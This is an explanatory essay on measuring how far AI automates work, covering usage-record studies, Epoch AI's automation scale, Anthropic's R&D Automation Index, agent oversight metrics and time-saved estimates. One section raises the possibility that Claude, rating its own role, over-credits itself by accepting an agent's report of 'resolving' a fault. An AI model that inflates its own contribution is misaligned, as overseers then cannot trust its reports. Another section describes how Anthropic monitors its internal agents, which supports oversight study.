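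OpenAI has since published data on the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links usage records to job titles and company finances. For the task analysis, a model classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, all sent about six months after each organisation adopted the product. The most common uses were writing, communication and bringing information together. However, a task label alone doesn't show whether people handed the task over or only asked a question about it.

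The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. A model that gives longer answers produces more text for the same task, so a sevenfold increase in text does not show a sevenfold increase in delegation. Nearly all of the text came from ordinary chat rather than from agents. For the move to agents, Chatterji and colleagues cite a separate study by Johnston and colleagues (2026), who used OpenAI's records to track the use of its coding agent, Codex.

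The choice of unit affects all these comparisons. A long discussion adds many messages to a count, while an instruction that keeps an agent working for an hour adds only one. People who delegate more may therefore send fewer messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers send many more messages than senior ones, which could mean that they rely on AI more or that they make smaller requests.

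### Who directs a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the division of labour more closely, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them as planning (such as what to build and when it is finished) or execution (such as which files to change and what code to write). It then labelled each decision as made by the person or by Claude.

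On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

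These results are consistent with a person setting the direction and an agent carrying out the work. But the classifier can only attribute decisions that appear in the session. If a team spent a week debating whether to build a feature before anyone opened Claude Code, none of that planning is in the record, so the 70% probably understates people's share of the planning. Counting decisions also gives them equal weight, although choosing the wrong product does more harm than choosing the wrong file.

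Users with more expertise got more work out of each prompt. In sessions that the classifier rated as novice, a prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with twelve actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand, which a senior employee may lack. Counting prompts is therefore a poor way to measure delegated work, since an expert may delegate twice as much with the same number of prompts.

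The kinds of work also changed over the seven months:

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% of sessions | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Analysing data and writing documents | About 10% | About 20% |

Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. The labels therefore separate coding from other work reasonably well. It is less clear why the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%. Newer models may write code with fewer faults, but the users also changed, with management, sales and legal occupations growing fastest outside software. The number of sessions spent fixing code could also have risen while their share fell. If total sessions had doubled, 19% of the new total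 would be more than 33% of the old one.

The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which programs start Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. People presumably direct the agent least in these sessions, so the study leaves out much of the work that companies have delegated most fully.

### Why a share of conversations is not a share of work

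"45% automation" means that 45% of conversations with Claude were classed as automation, not that AI has automated 45% of all work. The records leave out work that people do without Claude. A lawyer who has Claude write one email a week and does everything else herself would appear in the data as 100% automation.

Many of the conversations in usage records aren't work. Anthropic classed 46% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. O\*NET labels can hide this, because they describe the task and not the person doing it. If someone plans his own meals, the data may label the conversation as a dietitian's task.

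Each provider also sees only its own customers. A worker may use Claude for code, ChatGPT for letters and Copilot for spreadsheets, and none of the three companies can see all the work she does with AI. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of the conversations in the first report, while workers in those occupations account for about 4% of US employment.

Anthropic's figures can overstate how widely people use Claude. Handa and colleagues found that 36% of occupations had Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks. In the March 2026 edition, the share was about 49%. But the later figure combines all the samples so far, so it can't fall even if people stop using Claude for a task. A task also needs only 15 conversations out of a million, from as few as five people, to count as one in which people use AI.

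Conversations differ greatly in size, but each adds one to the total. Anthropic measured the computing used in work conversations by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Conversations that produced an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many, so an app took more than fifteen times as many tokens as an explanation. Weighting conversations by tokens would only partly fix this, because tokens are a poor guide to what the work is worth. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

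The records also cover only the chat itself, so Handa and colleagues could not see whether people used Claude's answer, checked it, rewrote it or threw it away. They point out that some conversations that look like automation may be augmentation, because the person edits the result in another program. A directive conversation could also be a failed delegation, if the person ignored the answer and did the task by hand.

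A larger sample reduces random error but not classifier error. In a random sample of a million conversations, chance would usually move a share of 45% by no more than about 0.1 percentage points, far less than the four points that a change of classifier made. Suppose the true automation share is 45%, and the classifier mislabels one in ten augmentation conversations and one in twenty automation conversations. The measured share will then be 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.10, or about 48%, even in a very large sample.

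### A worked example: one analyst's week

An invented analyst has a week of work that would take her 40 hours without AI. She has 20 conversations with an AI system.

| Work | Pattern | Conversations | Hours without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting tables and translating emails | Directive | 12 | 1 |
| Looking up methods | Learning | 6 | 1 |
| Writing two reports | Task iteration | 2 | 10 |
| Meetings, calls and other work | No AI | 0 | 28 |
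| **Total** | | **20** | **40** |

Automation makes up 12 of her 20 conversations, or 60%. Weighted by hours, it makes up 1 of the 12 hours of work in which she used AI, or about 8%. As a share of her whole week, it is 1 hour in 40, or 2.5%.

The next week she has the same work, but she hands one of the reports to an agent with a single prompt and uses what it writes. Her automation share by conversation rises only from 60% to 65%, because the label changes for just one conversation. Measured by hours, the share rises from 8% to 50% of the work in which she used AI, and from 2.5% to 15% of her week.

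If the provider logs the agent's work as 30 requests and labels each one directive, automation rises to 42 of 49 records, or 86%. Her work is the same as in the single-record version, so the extra 21 points come entirely from the logging.

An employer with its own logs could avoid some of these problems. It could group all the requests that belong to one job, leave out personal use and compare the result with a list of everything its staff do. It could also run every new classifier on the same set of old conversations to see how much the classifier alone changes the figures. It would still have to estimate how many hours the work would have taken without AI, as Anthropic has Claude do from the transcripts.

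## Rating how far each task is automated

A count of delegated tasks gives the same score to very different ways of working. Suppose two lawyers each have an AI system draft a contract. One dictates the terms clause by clause and corrects each clause as it appears. The other sends a single request, reads the result and signs it. A yes-or-no count records one delegated task for each lawyer. If the first lawyer later starts working like the second, the count will stay the same, although her employer would probably want to know.

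The labels "automation" and "augmentation" would distinguish the two lawyers, but there are only two labels, and each applies to a single conversation. A job can involve several conversations, two meetings and an hour at a whiteboard. Describing the whole job requires a graded scale and evidence about everything that went into the work.

### Where graded scales come from

Engineers needed such scales long before chatbots existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people could operate underwater vehicles remotely, and set out ten levels for dividing control between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. At level 1 the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of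 action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that a system needs more than one automation rating. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and designers can automate each of these to a different level. An AI system that searches 500 contracts for risky clauses and ranks them may do nearly all of the gathering and analysis, while a lawyer still decides which contracts to renegotiate and renegotiates them herself. An overall score of "half automated" would not show that division. Parasuraman and colleagues also wanted designers to consider how automation affects the operator, because people who mostly watch a reliable machine can lose track of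 what it is doing and miss its faults. The same concern applies to any rating that depends on a person supervising an AI agent.

### Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5

The scale now used most for AI research is simpler. Epoch AI published it in June 2026 with its list of research tasks. The right-hand column below shows one invented task at each of the six levels. In the example, an engineer has to find out why a model's error on its training data suddenly jumped during training, and fix the run.

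| Level | Epoch AI's meaning | The faulty training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | The engineer reads the charts and finds the cause herself |
| 1, marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but doesn't change how the work is done or who does it | She asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar warning means |
| 2, assists | AI makes parts of the task noticeably faster or better, while the person does most of the driving and reviews everything | AI writes a script to plot the error against each batch of data; she checks the script, runs it and works out the cause |
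| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while the person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | She has an agent search the logs, then test one machine, then repeat two training steps, and decides after each result what to try next |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while the person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result | She asks the agent to find the cause and propose a repair; it blames a corrupted batch, and she checks the evidence and approves a restart |
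| 5, autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent notices the jump, removes the batch and restarts the run; she reads about it the next morning |

Levels 0 to 2 mainly describe how much AI helps, while levels 3 to 5 mainly describe who is in charge, so a task can fit two levels at once. Suppose an agent writes a whole program from one request and an engineer then reads every line. Completing most of a task from a high-level request is level 4, but having a person review everything is part of the description of level 2. Two raters could therefore disagree by two levels without either making a mistake.

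Like the automation label in usage records, the scale does not measure difficulty, so a company could raise its share of level-4 work by handing over many easy tasks, such as renaming files.

Averaging the levels is also unsafe, because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and nothing in the scale justifies that. Reporting the share of work at each level is safer.

Epoch AI suggested that companies could improve on its staff's ratings with internal benchmarks. It also proposed sorting a company's AI usage logs by research task. Three months later, Anthropic applied the scale to its own work records.

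### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026, together with measurements of how it oversees its agents and divides its computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published the fullest press account of the method, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work", 2026).

Anthropic first sampled its internal work records from July 2026, including staff Slack messages and other documents, and compiled about 15,000 model development tasks from them. It then arranged the tasks in a tree with 542 nodes, made up of 378 narrow categories at the finest level and 164 broader groups. Each of the narrow categories would hold about 40 tasks on average.

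Next, Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model then rated the automation level. For the faulty training run, the first model might find messages in which an engineer asked an agent to diagnose the fault and later approved its repair. The second model would have to decide whether the engineer had directed each step (level 3) or only supervised (level 4).

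That procedure produced the August 2026 figures. It rated 26% of the measured work at level 4, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. When Claude "leads" a task, a person still approves the result and may also have set the goal, so the 26% doesn't necessarily mean that Claude ran a quarter of the company's research.

The absence of any level-5 work depends partly on how strictly one reads the scale. Epoch AI's definition allows "little or no" human involvement. In Mint's account of the index, an AI system at level 5 would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. If a person spends one minute signing off a week of an agent's work, that work might be rated 5 under Epoch AI's definition but would be rated 4 under Mint's stricter one.

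### How much weight the 26% can bear

Claude is rating how much of Anthropic's work Claude does. A model might credit its own family with too much, perhaps by accepting an agent's report that it "resolved" a fault when an engineer had told it where to look. A separate model does the rating, so the investigator doesn't grade its own findings, but two Claude models may misread the same evidence in the same way. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic listed the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the risks of such measurements, along with the lack of standard methods.

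The records may overstate or understate Claude's share of the work. Agents log nearly everything they do, but some human work goes unrecorded, such as when an engineer thinks through a problem on the way home. Suppose the records cover 100 units of work, of which Claude led 26, and people did another 25 units that nobody wrote down. Claude's true share would be 26 out of 125, or about 21%, not 26%. The records could also understate Claude's share, because staff tend to write to one another about work that has gone wrong. If agents complete routine jobs that nobody mentions on Slack, a sample of messages will contain too few of them.

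The figures for earlier months need more caution. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic's chart runs back to August 2025, but the company drew its task sample from July 2026. The older ratings were therefore presumably made in hindsight. Records from those months may be thinner, and a rater with only a brief note about an old task has to guess how the work was done. If it gives a low rating whenever a note doesn't mention AI, the past will look less automated than it was and the rise since then will look steeper.

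The work itself has also changed. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people led all 100 of a company's tasks in February. By August they still lead those 100, but AI agents have also taken on 35 small clean-up jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but its share of the original 100 is still zero. Anthropic's example of 800 fixes that would not otherwise have happened suggests that some of its level-4 work is of this kind.

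A cut-off between two levels can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose there are 30 kinds of task that take equal time, and AI does 50% of the work in the first, 51% in the second, and so on up to 79%. A rater gives a task level 4 if AI does at least 80% of the work, so none qualify. Over six months, the percentage done by AI rises by eight points in every kind of task. Eight of the 30 kinds now reach level 4, so the share at that level rises from 0% to 27%, while the average percentage of work done by AI rises only from 64.5% to 72.5%. Another eight-point gain would bring the share at level 4 to 53%.

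Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% could have happened this way if many tasks were near the top of level 3 in February and just above it by August. It could also reflect a real jump, since newer models may have been able to finish tasks that older ones left half done. To tell these explanations apart, a reader would need the full distribution for each month and a finer measure within level 3, such as how many instructions a person gave per task.

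The percentage of "work" also depends on how the categories were weighted. Mint, IT之家 and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, all report 26% without explaining the weighting. If each of the 378 finest categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories, which could take up far more or less than 26% of the staff's time. If the rater gave each category a single level, a busy category such as writing experiment code could also change the total by several points when it moved from level 3 to level 4.

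None of these problems could easily account for the whole rise. Hindsight would have to hide nearly all the level-4 work from February, which was only six months earlier, when the company was already using coding agents heavily. Claude therefore probably leads much more of the work than it did. The exact share is much less certain, and the speed of the rise is the least certain, because hindsight, new kinds of work and the cut-off can all exaggerate it.

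Anthropic calls the index a prototype and, according to IT之家, says that comparisons between AI companies still need common methods and independent verification. To address most of these doubts, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics such as the index. It also expects its figures to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow development. A slowdown could change which research the company does, so the share at level 4 could change even if Claude's abilities stayed the same.

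### What agents and their supervisors do

A rating is a judgement about who was in charge. Behavioural measures instead record what happened, such as how long an agent worked before it stopped, how often a person approved its actions, and how often someone interrupted it or took over. Software can log most of these without a model interpreting them, although deciding whether a person has "taken over" may still need judgement.

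Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied such measures to Claude Code. The study defined a turn as the stretch of work between a person's instruction and the point where the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed between October 2025 and January 2026. Over the same period, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which means that about one turn in a thousand lasted that long by January.

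Run length is also an imperfect sign of autonomy. An agent works longer if it is slow, if it gets stuck and keeps trying the same repair, or if its user gives it a bigger job. A faster model could do the same work just as independently in half the time.

Approvals and interruptions are hard to interpret as measures of autonomy. By default, Claude Code asks permission for many of its actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. In the Anthropic study, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. The two measures therefore conflict if fewer approvals are taken to mean more autonomy and more interruptions to mean less.

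The likely explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A new user who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next step, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. The interruption rate can therefore rise as autonomy rises, so anyone measuring autonomy should report it alongside the approval rate. Frequent approval doesn't prove close supervision, since people may click "yes" without reading.

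Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude may have become more independent, but the number also depends on what staff asked it to do. If they split their work into smaller sessions, interventions per session would fall even if interventions per finished job did not. Counting interventions per finished job, separately for easy and hard jobs, would avoid this problem.

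The oversight figures that Anthropic published with its index come from a different kind of record. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked all their actions before execution. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

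An automation rating depends on how often the people responsible for the tasks stepped in, which the monitoring figures don't include. The monitors look for dangerous actions, while the engineer who gave an agent its task may also read and correct its work, so people may supervise more than 50 pieces of agent work a week. Also, 100% monitoring doesn't mean that a person is directing the agents.

### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

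In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do research tasks under human direction when the tasks are well defined and would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. An intern that fits this definition could be at level 3 or level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, depending on how closely somebody directs it.

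Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because its definition includes human direction, and a human intern also asks for help. It could also fit level 4, at which a person may correct the agent's course. But it means that "automated" shouldn't be read as "without human intervention".

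An intervention can be anything from a one-sentence reminder of where a file is to a replacement of the agent's whole plan, so a count that treats all interventions equally cannot separate level 4 from level 3. OpenAI could publish the minutes people spent on each task and the share of the agent's work that remained in the final result.

The figure also leaves out the failures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and 60 succeed, 33 of them with human help. People intervened in 55% of the successes. The agent completed the other 45% alone, but those 27 tasks are only 27% of all the tasks it attempted. Anyone deciding whether to hand over the next task needs the 27%, because nobody knows beforehand which tasks will succeed.

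If the four to eight hours are the time a person would need, these tasks are also shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. An agent has more chances to go wrong on longer tasks, so people would probably have to step in at least as often on those.

OpenAI's claim and Anthropic's index can't be compared directly, because OpenAI described what its system can do with a well-defined task, while Anthropic estimated how much of its actual work Claude leads. A company could have an AI system as capable as an excellent research intern and still give it only a small part of the research.

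### How an outsider could check a rating

According to a summary by Globaia, METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. It found that AI mainly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". That fits the index's finding of no level-5 work. It does little to establish whether the true share at level 4 is 26%, 15% or 35%, since AI would be assisting people in all three cases.

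People with good access can still disagree about where to draw a line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Automation ratings have a similar line between levels 3 and 4, and where it is drawn accounts for the whole difference between "over 90%" and "26%".

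A more direct test would have people rate a sample of the same tasks. The outsider, not the company, should draw the sample at random from all 15,000 tasks. Two people who know AI research but don't work for the company would then rate each task separately, without seeing Claude's rating. They should have the underlying messages and logs as well as Claude's account of them, because a misleading account would mislead any rater who relied on it alone. They should also interview the staff involved in some of the tasks to find out what is missing from the records.

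To test for hindsight, the outsider could mix tasks from February and August and remove the dates. Model names and product features would reveal some dates, but raters would at least not know which answer would produce a rising trend.

The raters then need a measure of agreement that corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose they check 200 tasks, deciding only whether each is at level 4.

| | People: level 4 | People: another level | Total |
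|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude: level 4** | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| **Claude: another level** | 12 | 136 | 148 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Claude and the people agree on 28 + 136 = 164 tasks, or 82%. That sounds high, but most tasks are not at level 4, so two raters who guessed would often agree too. If Claude chose level 4 at random for 26% of tasks and people did so for 20%, they would agree on 0.26 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.80, or 64.4%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

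kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.82 − 0.644) ÷ (1 − 0.644), or about 0.49. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no better than chance, so the raters have closed about half the distance between guessing and full agreement. (For all six levels, a weighted version of kappa counts a disagreement between 2 and 4 as worse than one between 3 and 4.)

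The direction of the disagreements also matters. In this invented audit, Claude gave level 4 to 24 tasks that people put at another level, while people gave it to only 12 that Claude put at another level. Claude rates its own part in the work too highly, estimating the level-4 share at 26%, compared with 20% from people.

The outsider should also compare the two people's ratings with each other. If they agree closely (for example, with a kappa of 0.8) but both differ from Claude's, then Claude is probably applying the scale differently. If they agree with each other no better than with Claude's, the scale is too vague, and replacing Claude with human raters wouldn't help. The company would first have to decide how to rate cases such as a program that an agent writes alone and an engineer then reads line by line.

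With 200 tasks, an estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so it is only just distinguishable from 26%. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. Rating 1,000 tasks would take 1,000 hours if two raters each spent half an hour per task. That is a lot of work for a volunteer, but an organisation that evaluates AI companies could easily do it.

The raters could then check the ratings against logs of the work. Logs of level 4 tasks should contain a high-level request, a long stretch of work by the agent and few corrections, while logs of level 3 tasks should contain frequent instructions. If the logs look the same at both levels, the raters must be relying on something else, such as the words people use to describe the work.

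Confidentiality would be less of an obstacle here than it was for much of METR's evidence. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. A kappa, a corrected percentage and a table of disagreements would help competitors very little, and they could be published even if the tasks had to stay secret.

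## Estimating time saved from transcripts and surveys

An automation rating shows who did a task, but AI can save very different amounts of time on two tasks with the same rating. Estimating the saving requires knowing how long each task would have taken without AI. Experiments can test this, but they are slow and expensive. More cheaply, researchers can have an AI model read the transcript of a task and estimate how long a person would have needed, or they can survey the people who did the work.

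### A model reads the conversation

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied the first method to 100,000 conversations from Free, Pro and Max accounts on Claude.ai. Claude answered two questions about each conversation. One asked how many hours a competent professional would need to do what the assistant had done, given the right skills, background information and tools. The other asked how many minutes the user had spent, including time to write messages, read the answers, think and review. The saving is then:

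saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that using it cut the time by about 80% on average, a fivefold speed-up. A 90% saving would be a tenfold speed-up, so when savings are this high, small differences in them change the speed-up a lot. The estimated savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In the most extreme cases, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum work that Claude estimated would take a professional 4.5 hours, a speed-up of about 25 times.

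To check the estimates, Anthropic ran different wordings of the question about professionals on 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the wording made little difference. Anthropic also tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had recorded their real working times. Claude had only each task's title and description to work from. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

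Rank correlation measures whether longer tasks get longer estimates. If Claude had doubled every estimate, the correlation would have stayed at 0.44 while every speed-up doubled. The test therefore supports comparisons between tasks better than it supports the 80% figure. Claude tended to guess too high overall, although it underestimated the longest tasks. The software tasks also tested only the estimates of time without AI, which are one of the two numbers in the speed-up ratio.

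### Checking, correcting and starting again

The other half of the estimate is the time people spend working with AI, and much of that can happen outside the transcript. A user may check the figures in a report, rewrite its introduction or continue the work in another conversation. Anthropic says this is one reason its estimates may be too high. It notes that randomised experiments have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and negative savings, though many tested older models.

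A modest amount of unseen work can greatly change the result. The table starts from a task with Anthropic's average saving and adds a hypothetical 20 minutes of checking. The last row also assumes that the model overestimated how long a person would have needed.

| What the measurer assumes | Minutes with AI | Minutes without AI | Saving | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation is all the work | 18 | 90 | 80% | 5.0 |
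| The user also checks for 20 minutes | 38 | 90 | 58% | 2.4 |
| A person would have needed only an hour | 38 | 60 | 37% | 1.6 |

Failed attempts have a similar effect. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic compared speed-ups by task difficulty, measured as the years of schooling someone would need to understand the user's prompt. High-school-level tasks were sped up by a factor of 9, and college-degree-level tasks by a factor of 12. But Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, and it rated 66% of college-level tasks as successful, compared with 70% of those below high-school level. Anthropic concluded that harder tasks still gained more after allowing for failures, but by a smaller margin.

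That conclusion depends on the consequences of a failure. If each task takes an hour by hand, and the user has to do all of it by hand whenever Claude fails, a college-level task takes 5 minutes with Claude, plus a 34% chance of another 60 minutes. A high-school task takes just under 7 minutes, plus a 30% chance of another 60 (if the 70% success rate applies there too). Both average about 25 minutes, so both speed-ups fall to about 2.4 and the harder tasks lose their advantage. Many real failures are less serious than this, because the user can keep part of the answer or ask again, but a failure that nobody notices can be much more serious.

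The conversations also come from people who thought Claude could help. Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded less often as tasks got longer, as AI models do in METR's tests. But Claude succeeded half the time on Claude.ai tasks that would take a person around 19 hours, compared with about 2 hours for the same model in METR's tests. Anthropic attributes the difference to users breaking long tasks into steps, correcting Claude along the way and bringing tasks they expect it to do well. An average saving from such conversations shouldn't be applied to tasks that people chose not to bring to Claude.

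### A stricter test on seven people

METR (2026) tried to remove some of these errors in a study of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One model summarised each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results. The second model was instructed to count failed and abandoned work as zero and to leave out work that exists only because of the agent, such as setting it up or fixing its trivial bugs.

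METR estimated how long people spent working with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and adding up those in which the person typed a message. Each window counted once, even if the person was directing three agents. This method can miss time spent checking the AI's work. An engineer who types a request at 9:00, reads code until 9:35 and then types again has worked for at least 35 minutes, but METR would count only two windows, or 20 minutes.

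The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on how much more productive each person became. Staff also estimated the times for 34 of the transcripts, and the model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of theirs, and mostly higher. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it did not account for specialists working faster than general engineers. Epoch AI also calls such estimates noisy, and its own analysis used the median of several estimates and sorted the results into broad groups.

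Several METR staff also estimated, at the end of a few working days, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. All their estimates were lower than the transcript-based one. People's own estimates can be too high, so an even higher estimate from a model deserves particular caution.

The person with the largest speed-up ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, or it may mostly add tasks that matter less. Even a real speed-up on coding applies to only part of the day. In METR's example, a researcher who spends four hours coding at a speed-up of 4 and four hours in meetings does work in 8 hours that would have taken 20 without AI, so her overall speed-up is 2.5.

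### Cadillac tasks

A transcript can show that a task would have taken a week by hand, but not whether anyone would have spent that week on it. One METR employee looked back at eight pieces of work and judged that 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people would never have done without AI because they took too long, but now do in large quantities because they are quick. One of the two began building personal apps when Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken him months and now takes minutes. He had built almost none before, which suggests that an app was never worth months of work to him.

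His reasoning can put limits on the value of a task. Say an engineer spends 2 hours with an AI agent on a dashboard that would have taken her 50 hours by hand. A transcript study counts 48 hours saved. But the dashboard is worth less to her than 50 hours of other work, because she would not have given up that much for it. It is worth at least the 2 hours she did give up, if she chose sensibly. The real gain is therefore between zero and 48 hours, and the transcript study always reports the maximum.

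Thomas Kwa of METR uses the lower limit to value what he calls barely useful code, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. He argues that AI makes most people at METR less than 25 times faster at writing such code, so an amount that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of core code.

Cadillac tasks are the extreme case of a general problem, which is that people change what they do when AI changes how long things take. METR (2026) illustrates it with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and she starts to write eight of them along with her four documents. There are three ways to measure her gain:

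| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on her old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 1.33 times |
| Value of her output | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 1.41 times |
| Speed-up on her new tasks | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 1.50 times |

The middle row assumes that the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so each kind of work is worth more when she does more of the other. Under a wider range of assumptions, the gain in value still lies between the two speed-ups. The old-task figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of being able to do more of the work that AI has made faster. The new-task figure is too high because it values the extra code changes at the time they would have taken without AI. If AI cuts a code change from five hours to one, the three gains move further apart, to 1.67, 2.24 and 3. The ordering can fail if people misjudge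 where AI helps them or choose tasks for other reasons, such as enjoyment.

Transcript studies measure only new tasks for which people used AI. METR therefore thinks Anthropic's 80% time saving is too high to apply to whole O\*NET tasks, as Anthropic did when it estimated the effect on economic growth. A person may translate a paragraph five times as fast with Claude but still have to translate contracts line by line. If she uses Claude mainly for the paragraphs, her conversations will show a large speed-up even though most of her translation work takes as long as before.

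### From users to hours

Surveys can cover people who don't use AI and hours when nobody used it, which transcripts miss. Wording matters even for the easiest question, whether someone uses AI at all. A question about using AI to make goods or services would miss a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements, while a question about using AI in any part of the business would count it. The US Census Bureau changed the AI question in its survey of firms in November 2025, so a rise in AI use across that date could come partly from the new question. Trend estimates therefore need a new series starting at that date.

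We can learn little about hours from the share of firms or workers that use AI, so the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers how long they use generative AI and how much time it saves them. Multiplying such answers together gives an estimate of the time saved across all working hours. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 people who each work 40 hours a week.

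| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 40% of 1,000 | 400 people |
| Time each of them spends using it | 15% of 40 hours | 6 hours |
| Time each of them saves, at 20 minutes per hour of use | 6 × 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Saving over everyone's hours | (400 × 2) ÷ 40,000 | 2% |

A newspaper could report from the same survey that 40% of workers use AI, that AI saves its users 5% of their working time, or that it saves 2% of all working time. People can probably report reliably whether they have used AI, but they have to guess how many hours they used it. The time saved is even harder to estimate, because they never did the same work without AI.

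The chain is also a good way to test a figure from transcripts. If AI really saved users 80% of the time on everything they used it for, each hour of use would replace five hours of work and save four. Each user would save 24 hours a week and produce in 40 hours what used to take 64. The saving across all workers would be 24% instead of 2%. Employers would almost certainly notice a change that large, so either people use AI for far fewer hours than the example assumes, or much of what they do with it would not have been worth doing without it.

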